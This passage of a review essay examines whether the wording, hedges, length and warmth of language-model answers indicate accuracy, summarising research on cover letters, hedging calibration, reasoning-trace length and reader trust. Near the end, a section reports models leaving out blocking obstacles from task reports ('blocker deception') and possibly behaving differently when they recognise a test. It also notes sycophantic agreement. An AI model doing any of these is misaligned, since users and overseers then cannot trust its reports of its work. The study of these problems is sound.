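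Such prose is now common. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* estimates that authors used language models on at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. The estimate is based on a sudden rise in words that models favour. It covers the whole collection and can't show which abstracts were written with a model's help, so a reader of a complex abstract often won't know which of the two relationships applies.

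### Cover letters for graduate jobs

Two field experiments from Tilburg University put recruiters in a similar position. In the first, *Labor Market Signals* by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, 137 students each wrote a letter to one of four large companies, including Philips and PwC. The researchers randomly assigned them to write with or without ChatGPT. Two recruiters from the company then graded each letter without knowing about the two groups.

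ChatGPT raised the average grade by 0.22 standard deviations, though the statistical evidence for this was weak. As on Freelancer.com, the gain was largest among the lowest-graded letters. It came mostly from the opening and closing paragraphs. Letters written with ChatGPT had almost 40% fewer language errors but used longer words and were harder to read. The recruiters' willingness to offer an interview depended most on how clear the letter was and how well it explained the applicant's motivation. ChatGPT did not measurably improve either, though most students had asked it for help with the motivation section.

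The researchers conclude that ChatGPT did not improve the chance of an interview. But with only 137 letters, the experiment could have missed a real benefit. The estimate is positive, and its margin of error includes a doubling of the odds. On Freelancer.com, access to the writing tool seemed to raise callbacks by about 5%, but Cui and colleagues call that result suggestive because it did not hold up in their robustness checks.

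For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 401 human resources workers and asked each to grade five letters from the first. They told one group nothing about ChatGPT and told another that some applicants had used it. This warning did not change the grades, perhaps because the recruiters already believed 61% of applicants use such tools. When asked to pick out the letters written with ChatGPT, the recruiters were right 49% of the time, no better than chance.

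A third group of recruiters learned which applicants had used ChatGPT. They graded those applicants' letters about the same as recruiters who had only the general warning, but they were more willing to interview applicants who had written without help. This effect was strongest for good letters, so a strong letter regained some of its value as evidence once recruiters knew that the applicant had written it alone. The result for good letters is fragile, however, because it comes from hundreds of judgments of only four letters, two written with ChatGPT and two without.

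The Tilburg recruiters could not recognise a model's writing, but employers on Freelancer.com may have been able to. Tailoring lost more of its value there in letters from the writing tool than in other letters, which Cui and colleagues think may mean that employers recognised some of the tool's letters. Recognition may have been easier on Freelancer.com because the tool gave many applicants for the same job similar letters, whereas the Tilburg students had an hour to work on theirs.

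### Messages labelled as AI-assisted

Knowing that someone used AI also changes what people infer from an apology. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* reports two studies in which a total of 399 participants read an imagined message from someone they knew. Some versions ended with a label saying that AI had helped write parts of it.

In the first study, a friend called John either apologised for his part in a badly received neighbourhood event or blamed the participant for it. Participants rated how likely a warm person would be to write this way, and how likely a cold person would be, each on a scale from 1 to 9. The researchers then calculated

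evidence of warmth = rating for a warm person ÷ (rating for a warm person + rating for a cold person).

Ratings of 8 and 2, for example, give 0.8. A result of 0.5 means that the message gives no evidence about John's warmth. The label made an apology a weaker sign of warmth and a message of blame a weaker sign of coldness.

The second study added messages of thanks and boasting, and asked directly how warm the sender seemed. Labels made people who thanked or apologised seem less warm, but not people who boasted or blamed. Participants seem to have treated a labelled message as weaker evidence about the person, whether the message was kind or unkind. If they had simply disliked the use of AI, the label should have counted against every sender. Similarly, the Tilburg recruiters gave extra credit for unaided letters without marking down the others.

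In the first study, ChatGPT wrote both the apology and the message of blame, even in the versions without a label, so participants were reacting to their beliefs about how John wrote the message. The study can show that readers assume people who apologise without help are warmer, but not whether they are. The stories were also imaginary, and when a real friend apologises, the history between the two people may matter more than a label.

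### When the model itself is the signaller

In all the studies of AI-assisted writing, the hidden quality belonged to a person, and a model helped write the text used to judge it. For example, an employer who reads a proposal wants to know how well the worker writes code. When a model writes the proposal, the wording depends much less on the worker's skill.

A chatbot's user, by contrast, wants to know whether the answer is right. The model produces both the answer and its style, and human effort never linked the two, so making writing easier could not have broken such a link. The declining value of cover letters is therefore not evidence of whether a model says "I'm fairly confident" more often with correct answers than with wrong ones.

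Galdin and Silbert expect language models to damage signals when people write to persuade, as job applicants do, and to improve communication when people write to inform, as employers do when describing a job. This fits signalling models in which free signals can be honest if the two sides share enough interests. A chatbot's answer could resemble either kind of writing, depending on how much its training rewarded accuracy or approval.

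The market studies provide more evidence about how receivers adjust. Employers on Freelancer.com began to give tailored letters less weight within a month, but they had advantages that a chatbot's user often lacks. For a typical job, an employer could compare about 50 applications side by side and see each worker's past reviews. The traveller with the expiring passport sees one answer, with no record of how often the model has been wrong about border rules.

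## Measurements of models: does style follow accuracy?

Researchers can test whether a stylistic feature indicates accuracy by marking a model's answers right or wrong and comparing how often the feature appears in each group. Many have done this for hedges and answer length. Studies of wording match have mostly measured how much of it occurs, without comparing right and wrong answers.

### Wording match

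Language models often match their partner's wording more closely than people do. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, tested 16 models, made up of base and instruction-tuned assistant versions of Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3 in four sizes each. The dialogues came from film scripts, American radio interviews and conversations written by learners of English. Each model read at least five turns and then took over one speaker's part. The researchers compared its replies with what the original speaker had said at the same point, and with remarks picked at random from the same collection.

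They measured how closely each reply matched the turn just before it. For length, and for the frequency of function words such as pronouns and articles, they used

match = 1 − |*a* − *b*| ÷ (*a* + *b*),

where *a* and *b* are the values for the two turns. A 12-word reply to an 8-word remark scores 0.8. They also counted shared proper nouns and the share of words in the reply that the other speaker had just used. With 16 models and three collections, there were 48 comparisons for each feature.

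| Feature | Model matched more closely than a random remark | Model matched more closely than the original speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 39 of 48 | 30 of 48 |
| Function words | 44 of 48 (average of nine classes) | 5 to 27 of 48, depending on the class |
| Proper nouns | 48 of 48 | 17 of 48 |
| Reused words | 41 of 48 | 38 of 48 |

The human standard was not very demanding. In the film scripts, for example, the original lines matched function words better than random lines did in only one of the nine word classes. Some of the models' matching was accidental. The largest base Llama model used few quantifiers (words such as "some"), whether or not the other speaker had just used one. Only 27% of the remarks it replied to contained a quantifier, so a model that seldom uses them will usually seem to match.

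Instruction-tuned models matched wording less than base models did on most features. Larger models also matched slightly less than smaller ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The higher matching in base models suggests that approval from raters did not create the habit, because base models are not trained on ratings. Blevins and colleagues suggest that matching comes from learning to continue documents, which often have one author and a consistent style. If so, most matching is, in the terms of signalling theory, a by-product of how models learn to write.

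Proper nouns are an exception. Instruction-tuned models repeated them more than base models or people did. Raters may like seeing the names from their own question, but an answer that stays on the subject will also repeat those names, and the study cannot separate the two explanations.

An assistant can also match a user's level of expertise. In *Speaking the Right Language*, Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025) examined 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from June 2024. GPT-4 Turbo rated each side's expertise from novice to expert, and a language model estimated the user's satisfaction from the text. Copilot wrote at one of the top two levels in 77% of the conversations, while only 7% of users did.

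Users seemed satisfied with expert answers whatever their own level. They seemed dissatisfied when Copilot wrote below their level, at least in complex tasks, where the correlation between this gap and satisfaction was −0.29, compared with −0.04 in simple tasks. But users wrote more when Copilot's level was close to their own. These are correlations between ratings that models produced, so they do not show that the level of the answers caused either effect. If expert-level answers did make users more satisfied, a developer that trained for satisfaction would have a reason to make every answer sound expert, including the wrong ones.

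Neither study recorded whether the answers were correct, and in the dialogue study many of the replies made no claim that could be right or wrong. No published study seems to compare how often borrowed phrases appear in right and wrong answers to the same questions, so the prediction that wording match has a likelihood ratio of 1 remains untested. Until someone tests it, the traveller has no reason to think the passport rule more or less likely to be true because the model repeated "about to run out". A fairly simple experiment would be to put each of several thousand factual questions to a model in different wordings, mark the answers, and compare how often borrowed phrases appear in the right and wrong ones.

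### How often hedged answers are right

A phrase such as "fairly certain" may not mean to a model what it means to a person, but it could still be useful if it always accompanied the same level of accuracy. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested this with a measure they call *marker confidence*:

marker confidence = correct answers containing the phrase ÷ all answers containing the phrase.

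They calculated it for every phrase that seven models used on seven sets of questions, including school mathematics, medicine and law. They then used the figures to predict accuracy on new questions. The predictions were wrong by an average of 8 percentage points when the new questions came from the same set, and by 18 points when they came from a different set. The 18-point error is about the same as the 17-point error the researchers got by asking the models for a percentage.

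Part of this shift between sets comes from differences in the model's overall accuracy, which affects marker confidence even when a phrase's likelihood ratio stays the same. Answers containing a phrase with a likelihood ratio of 3 are correct 92% of the time on a set where the model gets 80% right, and 67% of the time on a set where it gets 40% right, although the phrase is equally informative in both. The data fit this explanation to some extent, since a phrase's accuracy rose and fell with the model's overall accuracy (the correlation averaged 0.76).

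The ranking of phrases by accuracy is a better test. If each phrase had a fixed likelihood ratio, the phrase with the highest accuracy on an easy set would also have the highest accuracy on a hard one. But the average correlation between rankings on different sets was only 0.21, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship, and the best model reached only 0.37. Chance affects the ranking of rare phrases, but the average was still 0.21 when Liu and colleagues counted only phrases with at least 100 uses. A reader who learned from one subject that a model's "fairly certain" is safer than its "probably" could not rely on this in another subject.

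The phrases also covered a narrow range of accuracy. Only 4 of the 49 combinations of model and question set included a phrase for which fewer than 10% of the answers were correct, so the models had almost no way to show that an answer was very likely wrong. More accurate models used their phrases more consistently, but the sample included only seven models.

### Hedges by the model's own standard

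A model's hedges could accurately reflect its own certainty even when its answers are wrong. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether hedges reliably reflect certainty in 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They told the models to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. To estimate how certain a model was of a sentence, they had it answer the same question several more times and measured the share of those answers that did not contradict the sentence. They averaged this share over all sentences with a given phrase to get the model's internal confidence for that phrase, and treated the absence of a hedge as another phrase.

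The table gives the results for five of the models. The errors are average gaps, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the confidence the researchers expected from a phrase and the confidence they measured. Spread is the standard deviation of the phrases' values divided by their average.

| Model | Error on the same question set | Error on a different set | Correlation of rankings between sets | Spread between phrases |
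|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.29 |

The rankings look much more stable than the ones Liu and colleagues found. Most models had a correlation of at least 0.68. But much of this stability came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it stayed at about 0.78 for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. For most models, the presence of a hedge is more dependable than the choice of hedge.

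Gemini 3.1 Pro has the smallest errors in the table, but this may not reflect skilful hedging, because its phrases all accompanied nearly the same level of confidence. If every phrase goes with a confidence of about 0.9, a prediction of 0.9 will seldom be far off, and the reader will learn almost nothing from the choice of phrase. A model that marks every answer "80% sure" and is right 80% of the time has the same problem.

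Agreement between repeated answers is also an imperfect measure of certainty. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared three ways of estimating a model's confidence and found that the choice of method strongly affected how faithfully the model's wording appeared to express that confidence. The wording generally appeared less faithful when confidence was estimated from repeated answers than when either of the other two methods was used.

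A model's repeated answers can also agree and be wrong. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two models with and without lengthy reasoning before they answered. On one set of mathematics problems, the chance that two of the smaller model's wrong answers to the same problem were identical rose from 38% without reasoning to 51% with it. The chance rose in all ten of Althoubi's comparisons. A model that hedged only when its repeated answers disagreed would therefore sometimes give wrong answers without a hedge.

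### How well hedges separate right from wrong

Readers interpret a model's hedges as they would a person's, so it also matters whether the hedges, as people understand them, track the model's accuracy. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, paid people to rate how confident hedged sentences sounded and trained a small model to imitate the ratings. They then used that model to score how confident several language models sounded when answering short factual questions.

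Their main measure of separation is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer sounds more confident than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The first figure in each cell is for plain questions, and the second is for questions with an instruction to hedge when uncertain.

| Model | SimpleQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
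| GPT-5 mini | 0.76, 0.81 | 0.54, 0.60 | 0.57, 0.67 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.47, 0.56 | 0.63, 0.68 | 0.68, 0.72 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.51, 0.70 | 0.53, 0.62 | 0.57, 0.71 |

With plain questions, which are what most users ask, hedges often predicted accuracy little better than chance. The instruction improved them in all nine cases. These results modestly support the idea that a free stylistic feature can carry information about accuracy, and they show that the amount depends on the prompt. Tao and colleagues counted a refusal to answer as zero confidence, so GPT-5 mini's high score on SimpleQA should be read with some caution. A refusal is a useful warning, but it differs from a confident or doubtful tone.

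Calibration was poor even with the instruction. The average gap between how confident the answers sounded and how often they were right ranged from 19 percentage points for Qwen3-235B to 63 points for gpt-oss-120b, both on SimpleQA. SimpleQA is difficult (GPT-5 mini gets only about 20% of it right), so a model that keeps its usual assured tone there will be badly overconfident.

The models' hedges left out much of the available information about their accuracy. When Tao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on NQ-Open, its hedges had an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.74 when they asked it for a numerical confidence and 0.71 when they checked whether its repeated answers had the same meaning. The model's right and wrong answers therefore differ in a detectable way, which honest hedging requires.

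These studies of hedges tested models released between 2024 and early 2026. Comparable measurements for models released in late 2026 do not seem to be public. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test for hallucinations in cases that users had flagged. Such a test can show whether a model makes fewer mistakes, which is separate from whether it sounds less sure when it makes one. Newer models are more accurate on many tasks, so any given answer is more likely to be right, but the likelihood ratios of their hedges could have moved in either direction.

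### Rhetoric and evidence

A text can sound careful without giving any grounds for its caution. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, separates *genuine* markers of uncertainty, such as "might" or a reference to evidence, from *performed hesitancy*, such as a remark that a matter is complex. Bakhshi compared 75 essays by human experts, 75 by other human writers and 75 by four language models, and counted these markers along with rhetorical devices. The counts feed into a score for how far rhetoric outruns evidence:

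divergence = devices per sentence × performed hesitancy per sentence ÷ (1 + genuine markers per sentence).

| | Human experts | Other human writers | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine markers per sentence | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Performed hesitancy per sentence | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Parallel groups of three per essay | 3.7 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Rhetorical questions per essay | 5.6 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
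| Essays that end on an open question | 3% | 8% | 24% |
| Divergence | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.017 |

The divergence score is roughly twice as high for models as for experts. Performed hesitancy is also twice as common in the models' answers, and because the formula multiplies by it, this could account for the whole difference. The score therefore adds little to the simpler finding that the models wrote more empty cautious phrases.

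The prompt could explain even that finding. Bakhshi told the models to acknowledge a counterargument and "engage honestly with uncertainty", while the human essays came from magazines, institutes and websites whose writers had no such instruction. Bakhshi thinks the wording probably reduced performed hesitancy in the models' essays, but it could just as well have increased it. In addition, a language model did the annotation, which was not fully checked against human annotators.

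The study did not examine whether any claim was true. "Genuine" describes the form of a phrase, so a reference to an invented experiment would count as genuine. The most relevant result is that the models spread the devices more evenly through an essay than human writers did, which Bakhshi attributes to stylistic habit. A device that turns up at regular intervals regardless of the argument cannot help a reader find the well-supported parts. But regular spacing is only indirect evidence, and a direct test would compare the rhetoric around true claims with the rhetoric around false ones.

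### Length

Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning (a *trace*) before they answer, tend to be wrong more often when the trace is long. In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) compared six of these models with the ordinary models they were made from, on ten sets of questions. In the reasoning models, a short trace predicted a correct answer about as well as the model's stated confidence did. Adding the two measures together predicted correctness better than either one alone in 110 of 120 comparisons among the larger models, so the measures seem to carry partly different information.

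Every extra token takes computation, so length requires more of it than any other stylistic feature. Longer reasoning tends to accompany worse answers, because models tend to write more when a problem is hard for them. A reader who took effort as a sign of quality would expect the opposite. Length is therefore an informative cue, but the computation it requires has nothing to do with its reliability. It could stop being informative if developers trained models to reason briefly, or at length, whatever the difficulty.

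Length is a weak guide to whether a single answer is correct. *U-Space* (2026) measured traces on four sets of questions and found that the median wrong trace was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median correct one. But the lengths of wrong and correct traces overlapped heavily, and a user would also have to know what length is normal for that model and that kind of question.

In Althoubi's data, how well an answer's length predicts whether it is correct depends strongly on the kind of question. Eight model configurations each answered 1,171 problems eight times, for a total of 74,944 answers. Length had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.97 on mathematics problems with open answers and 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice questions. It also lost more of its predictive value than almost any other measure when Althoubi tested the measures on problem sets other than those used to develop them.

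The two studies differ on why length is related to accuracy. Devic and colleagues found almost no relationship in the ordinary models and concluded that training for reasoning creates it. Althoubi found the relationship about equally strong with and without reasoning on one set of mathematics problems (average AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.88), and strongest in a Gemma model that had not been trained for reasoning. Althoubi attributes the difference to the questions: answers to open mathematics problems vary greatly in length, whereas most of the questions that Devic and colleagues used leave little room for variation. This accounts for both sets of results. Length can therefore be informative without training for reasoning, though such training may be one way to make it so.

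### Words of doubt in reasoning

Reasoning traces contain many words such as "maybe" and "wait". Devic and colleagues call these *forking tokens* because they tend to occur where the model gives substantial probability to several continuations. They avoid the phrase "expressions of doubt", which might suggest too human a process. Counting forking tokens predicts errors well, and even counting only the single most uncertain kind works.

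A longer trace has more room for hedges, however, so the number of hedges may simply reflect length. Althoubi tested this on the mathematics problems with Qwen3-8B. The number of hedges in an answer had an AUROC of 0.81, but this fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, after a statistical correction for length. Dividing the number of hedges by length instead gave 0.61, which suggests that hedges may carry a little information beyond length, depending on the correction used.

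*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) found a clearer effect in one of its two tasks, after controlling for trace length, model and problem. On H-ARC, a collection of abstract puzzles, wrong traces had about 0.4 more hedges per 1,000 characters than correct ones. In the other task, the estimate was too uncertain to show a difference. Hedges therefore sometimes give information about correctness that length does not, but nobody has shown that this holds across many kinds of problem.

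Whether a model checks its work after expressing doubt may matter more than the doubt itself. For example, a model may write "maybe it is three months" and then check the rule, or it may move straight on. *SELFDOUBT* therefore proposes the *hedge-to-verify ratio*, which compares expressions of doubt with explicit self-checking. This measure needs only the text of one trace, while other methods need repeated answers or probabilities that companies often keep private. By Althoubi's standard, it should also have to outperform length alone before anyone concludes that the wording is informative.

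### Biased advice in the Crawford–Sobel game

In the cheap-talk experiment by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, models playing the biased consultant usually added their bias to a hidden number between 0 and 1 and reported the sum. The researchers collected 39,569 messages from eight models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

The table shows how much of the available information about the hidden number the messages conveyed, where 1 is everything and 0 is nothing. (It leaves out Llama 3.3 70B, which often ignored the required format.)

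| Bias | Intervals in the most informative equilibrium | Information conveyed in that equilibrium | Information conveyed by the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models conveyed 1.8 times as much information as the theory allows in equilibrium at the smallest bias and 4.5 times as much at the largest. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of the sum of the true number and the bias. Telling the models to be honest or to maximise their own payoff made hardly any difference.

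The messages stayed informative because the exaggeration was constant. The receiver was a program that had learned from other messages how each model's reports related to the truth. It could therefore remove the bias, and the models gained nothing by exaggerating.

Vagueness would have cost them more. With a bias of 0.12 and the squared losses of the consultant example, a receiver who works out the true number leaves the model with a loss of 0.12², or 0.014. If the model reports only whether the number is below or above 0.26, as in the equilibrium, the receiver has to guess the middle of an interval, and the average loss becomes

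(0.26³ + 0.74³) ÷ 12 + 0.12² ≈ 0.050,

more than three times as much. The equilibrium describes a receiver and sender who have each adapted to the other. It is not the sender's best reply to a receiver that can already decode exact reports.

The experiment also did nothing to push the models towards the equilibrium. They did not learn from one message to the next, and styles of message that earned better payoffs did not become more common, as they would under natural selection or in training, so the models kept the habits they already had. The researchers had expected instruction tuning to make models reveal more than the theory predicts, but they did not test any models without it, so the experiment cannot show where the habit comes from. People in laboratory versions of the game also tend to reveal more than the theory predicts.

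Lack of ability is a poor explanation, at least for the reasoning models. When the researchers told the models how many intervals the equilibrium has, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%. The four models without reasoning almost never did. The formula is in textbooks, so the reasoning models may have recalled it rather than worked it out. When the researchers instead gave a false count, for which no equilibrium exists, Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes ignored it and named an interval from the true equilibrium, while GPT-5.5 mostly followed it.

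Most chatbot users are in a worse position than the receiver in this game. A client who took the consultant's report at face value would spend exactly what the consultant wants, and even a suspicious client could not correct the report without knowing the bias. Hedges are even harder to correct because their relation to accuracy varies by subject, so there is no constant amount to subtract.

In the same experiment, a software error made GPT-5.5's reports look less informative than they were. The researchers' original program took the first number in each message as the report, so it read "Interval 7" as the number 7. At a bias of 0.01, most of GPT-5.5's reports stated the equilibrium intervals precisely, but the program scored the reports as conveying only 0.17 of the information. The corrected figure was 0.54. The researchers found the mistake when they checked the messages directly. Studies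 that use software to turn hedges into confidence scores run a similar risk, because an error in the software can look like a fault in the model.

### Obstacles that models leave out

When a model carries out a task rather than answering a question, the user often has only its final report to go on. A report that mentions no problems suggests that there were none. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026, and its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares them with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The new models scored about the same on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception".

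Such omissions make every report that mentions no problem less informative. Suppose a missing file blocks 10 of 100 tasks, and a model always reports success on the other 90. If it mentions the missing file in nine of the blocked tasks, 91 reports mention no problem, and one of them (about 1%) is for a failed task. If it mentions the file in only six, 94 reports mention no problem, and four of them (about 4%) are for failed tasks. The reports read the same in both cases, so the user would have to open the files to notice the difference.

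OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. Like the hedges that Tao and colleagues measured, the model's disclosures depend partly on its instructions. The omission rate in ordinary use is harder to know, because a model may report obstacles more often when it recognises a test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested.

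## Experiments on readers: which styles change trust

A style can change how much people trust an answer whether or not it indicates accuracy. In most experiments on chatbot users, participants rate their trust or satisfaction. Some experiments also record reliance, meaning what people do with the answer. Only a few test whether a style helps people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. A style that makes people accept more right and wrong answers alike increases trust without giving them any information about accuracy.

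### Wording match between people

Communication accommodation theory, which Howard Giles and colleagues developed, holds that people adjust their speech to manage social distance, moving towards a partner's wording to get closer and away from it to set themselves apart. In Pickering and Garrod's account, matching prevents misunderstandings, because speakers who repeat each other's terms and sentence structures come to understand the subject in the same way.

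*The Adaptation Paradox* (Brandt and Wang, 2025) cites two studies of how people match each other's use of function words, by Niederhoffer and Pennebaker (2002) and Ireland and colleagues (2011). People use these words with little awareness, and pairs who matched more closely tended to have more rapport. *Talk to Me on My Level* (Spillner and Wenig, 2021) describes a study by Thomas and colleagues of conversations in which people sought information from each other. No single style worked best, but people found the task less demanding when their styles were similar.

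These are correlations, so a good conversation may produce the matching. They also concern the relationship between the speakers and the effort of talking, and do not show that people who match are more often right.

In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) examined real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages and found that users matched the model's style about as much as they would match another person's.

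### Chatbots that match their users

Spillner and Wenig tested the effect of matching a user's language with Konrad, a chatbot that answered questions about films at a fictional cinema. Seventy-five people, most of them native German speakers, used it in English to find a film they would want to see. Konrad's answers came from templates, so the researchers could change the wording without changing the information. One version did not adapt to the user's wording. Another used the user's terms, so that someone who asked about a film's "story" read about its "story" instead of its "plot". The third rearranged the user's question into an answer, copying its sentence structure as well as its terms.

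| Average rating | No matching | User's terms | User's terms and sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (out of 100) | 45.6 | 37.0 | 34.4 |
| Frustration (out of 100) | 54.6 | 36.2 | 38.2 |
| Engagement (1 to 5) | 2.71 | 3.04 | 2.94 |

Users were significantly less frustrated when the chatbot Konrad adopted their terms, and their workload was significantly lower when it also copied their sentence structure, both compared with no matching. Matching made no notable difference to their opinion of Konrad or to how much they thought it knew. Every version failed to answer or answered wrongly about a quarter of the time, so matching made the task feel easier but didn't make the chatbot much better.

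With 25 people per version, the study could reliably detect only a large difference, of about 0.8 standard deviations, so it could have missed a modest effect on perceived knowledge. Spillner and Wenig add that the matching versions also had more varied and less formal wording, which might explain the higher engagement. Or seeing their own term in the reply may have assured users that Konrad had understood the question. In that case, they treated the match as a cue to understanding, which it can be, rather than as a sign of knowledge.

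Brandt and Wang found that matching a user's style can backfire. They had 162 Americans chat with a companion chatbot for ten minutes. About half talked to a version with one steady style. For the others, before each reply, software analysed the function words in the user's last five messages and turned the result into an instruction for the chatbot, such as to sound casual and sociable. Participants did not know which version they had.

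People found the matching version less satisfying and less personal. They even rated it less adaptive, at 3.74 out of 5 against 4.14 for the steady version. The difference in rated trust fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). Brandt and Wang think the shifts in tone made the chatbot seem inconsistent, but they did not test this explanation directly.

The evidence that matching itself did the harm is weak. On average, the two versions did not differ significantly in how closely they matched their users, though the match faded during conversations with the steady version and held up better with the other. The experiment therefore tests a changing style more than a close match. The researchers also examined seven main outcomes, and none of the effects of style would remain significant after a standard correction for that many tests.

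Hoegen and colleagues, cited by Spillner and Wenig, found that users rated a voice assistant as more trustworthy when it matched their style. According to Brandt and Wang, such effects appear mainly among people with a considerate, less involved way of talking.

The traveller's borrowed phrase, "about to run out", resembles Konrad's matching more than the companion chatbot's because it repeats particular words without changing the general tone. Based on Konrad's evidence, the phrase might make the exchange less tiring without making the model seem better informed. Neither experiment measured whether people accept more wrong answers from a chatbot that matches them.

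### Friendly and empathic replies

A chatbot can also stay friendly whatever the user's style. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) gave 312 people up to eight minutes to find an embassy on a map with the help of a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. The chatbot was either warm and encouraging or brief and businesslike, and it described the same route in both versions. Another 158 people got written step-by-step instructions instead of a chatbot.

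With the friendly chatbot, 76% of people picked the right building, compared with 62% with the brief one. Users of the friendly chatbot also rated the conversation about 6 points higher on a scale from 19 to 133. The people with plain instructions did best. The friendly chatbot also repeated directions when users seemed confused and sometimes mentioned landmarks, so its warmth may not be what helped.

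Derner and colleagues found that people who picked the right building were not significantly more satisfied than those who did not, after adjusting for tone, gender and how often they used chatbots. None of them learned whether their choice was correct. Both chatbots gave the correct route, so the experiment shows that people followed correct directions more successfully from the friendly one. It did not test whether they would also have followed wrong directions from it more readily.

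The influence of warmth may depend on the stakes. For the student thesis *How Supportive and Precise AI Communication Styles Influence Adherence to AI Advice*, Su showed 227 people a conversation in which a woman called Anna asks a chatbot about a security alert or about wearing a mask. A supportive reply produced slightly more emotional trust, the feeling that the chatbot cares, than a precise one. When the risk was low, people with more emotional trust said they were more likely to follow the advice. When the risk was high, only trust in the chatbot's competence predicted how likely people said they were to follow it.

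Su measured intentions, and readers themselves had nothing to lose, even in the high-risk stories. Anna was a student in the low-risk versions and in her sixties or seventies in the others, so readers may also have been responding to her age.

Agreeing with the user can also increase trust. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) cites an experiment by Sun and Wang in which agreeable behaviour increased trust when the model was otherwise less friendly. A model that agrees with everyone will also agree with false beliefs, so users' trust in its agreement is most misplaced when they are wrong.

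People also tend to rate models' emotional support as more empathic than support written by humans. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues propose in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* that models have learned a formula people like. They divided the language of 3,265 replies from six models and 1,290 from people into ten tactics, such as validating a feeling or paraphrasing what the person said. One sequence of tactics fitted 83–90% of the models' replies, and 60–83% in a separate sample, while human replies were more varied.

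A paraphrase that is part of a formula is weak evidence that the rest of the reply suits the person's situation. But comparing the texts does not show that the formula causes the high ratings, or that people act on the advice that comes with it.

### Confident phrases and long explanations

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Each of the 301 participants read 40 answers, with explanations, from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct without seeing the probability the model had assigned to it. The researchers then compared the participants' estimates with the models' probabilities.

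With the models' usual explanations, participants' estimates had an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than guessing. The models' own probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78. The probabilities therefore contained information about accuracy that the explanations did not convey. On multiple-choice questions, participants also tended to overestimate how often the models were right.

In a second experiment, the explanations began with a phrase such as "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and then gave no reasons, brief reasons or long ones. Confident phrases and longer explanations both made people more confident in the answer. But the AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, so the extra text did not help people separate right answers from wrong ones. Because the researchers had set the length by instruction, it could not reflect how hard a question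 was. Participants still treated a longer explanation as a better sign, although long reasoning traces tend to accompany wrong answers.

Other experiments with explanations had similar results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people's average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 when they saw an explanation as well as the AI's prediction, but their accuracy did not improve. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes work by Schemmer and colleagues in which explanations led people to accept more correct recommendations but did not help them reject incorrect ones.

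To estimate what well-placed hedges would do, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgments in which the phrase happened to match the model's internal probability. In this subset, people's confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and they distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than with the usual explanations. This is good evidence that readers can use hedges that track accuracy, but it is a simulation, because no participant used a model that hedged reliably throughout the experiment.

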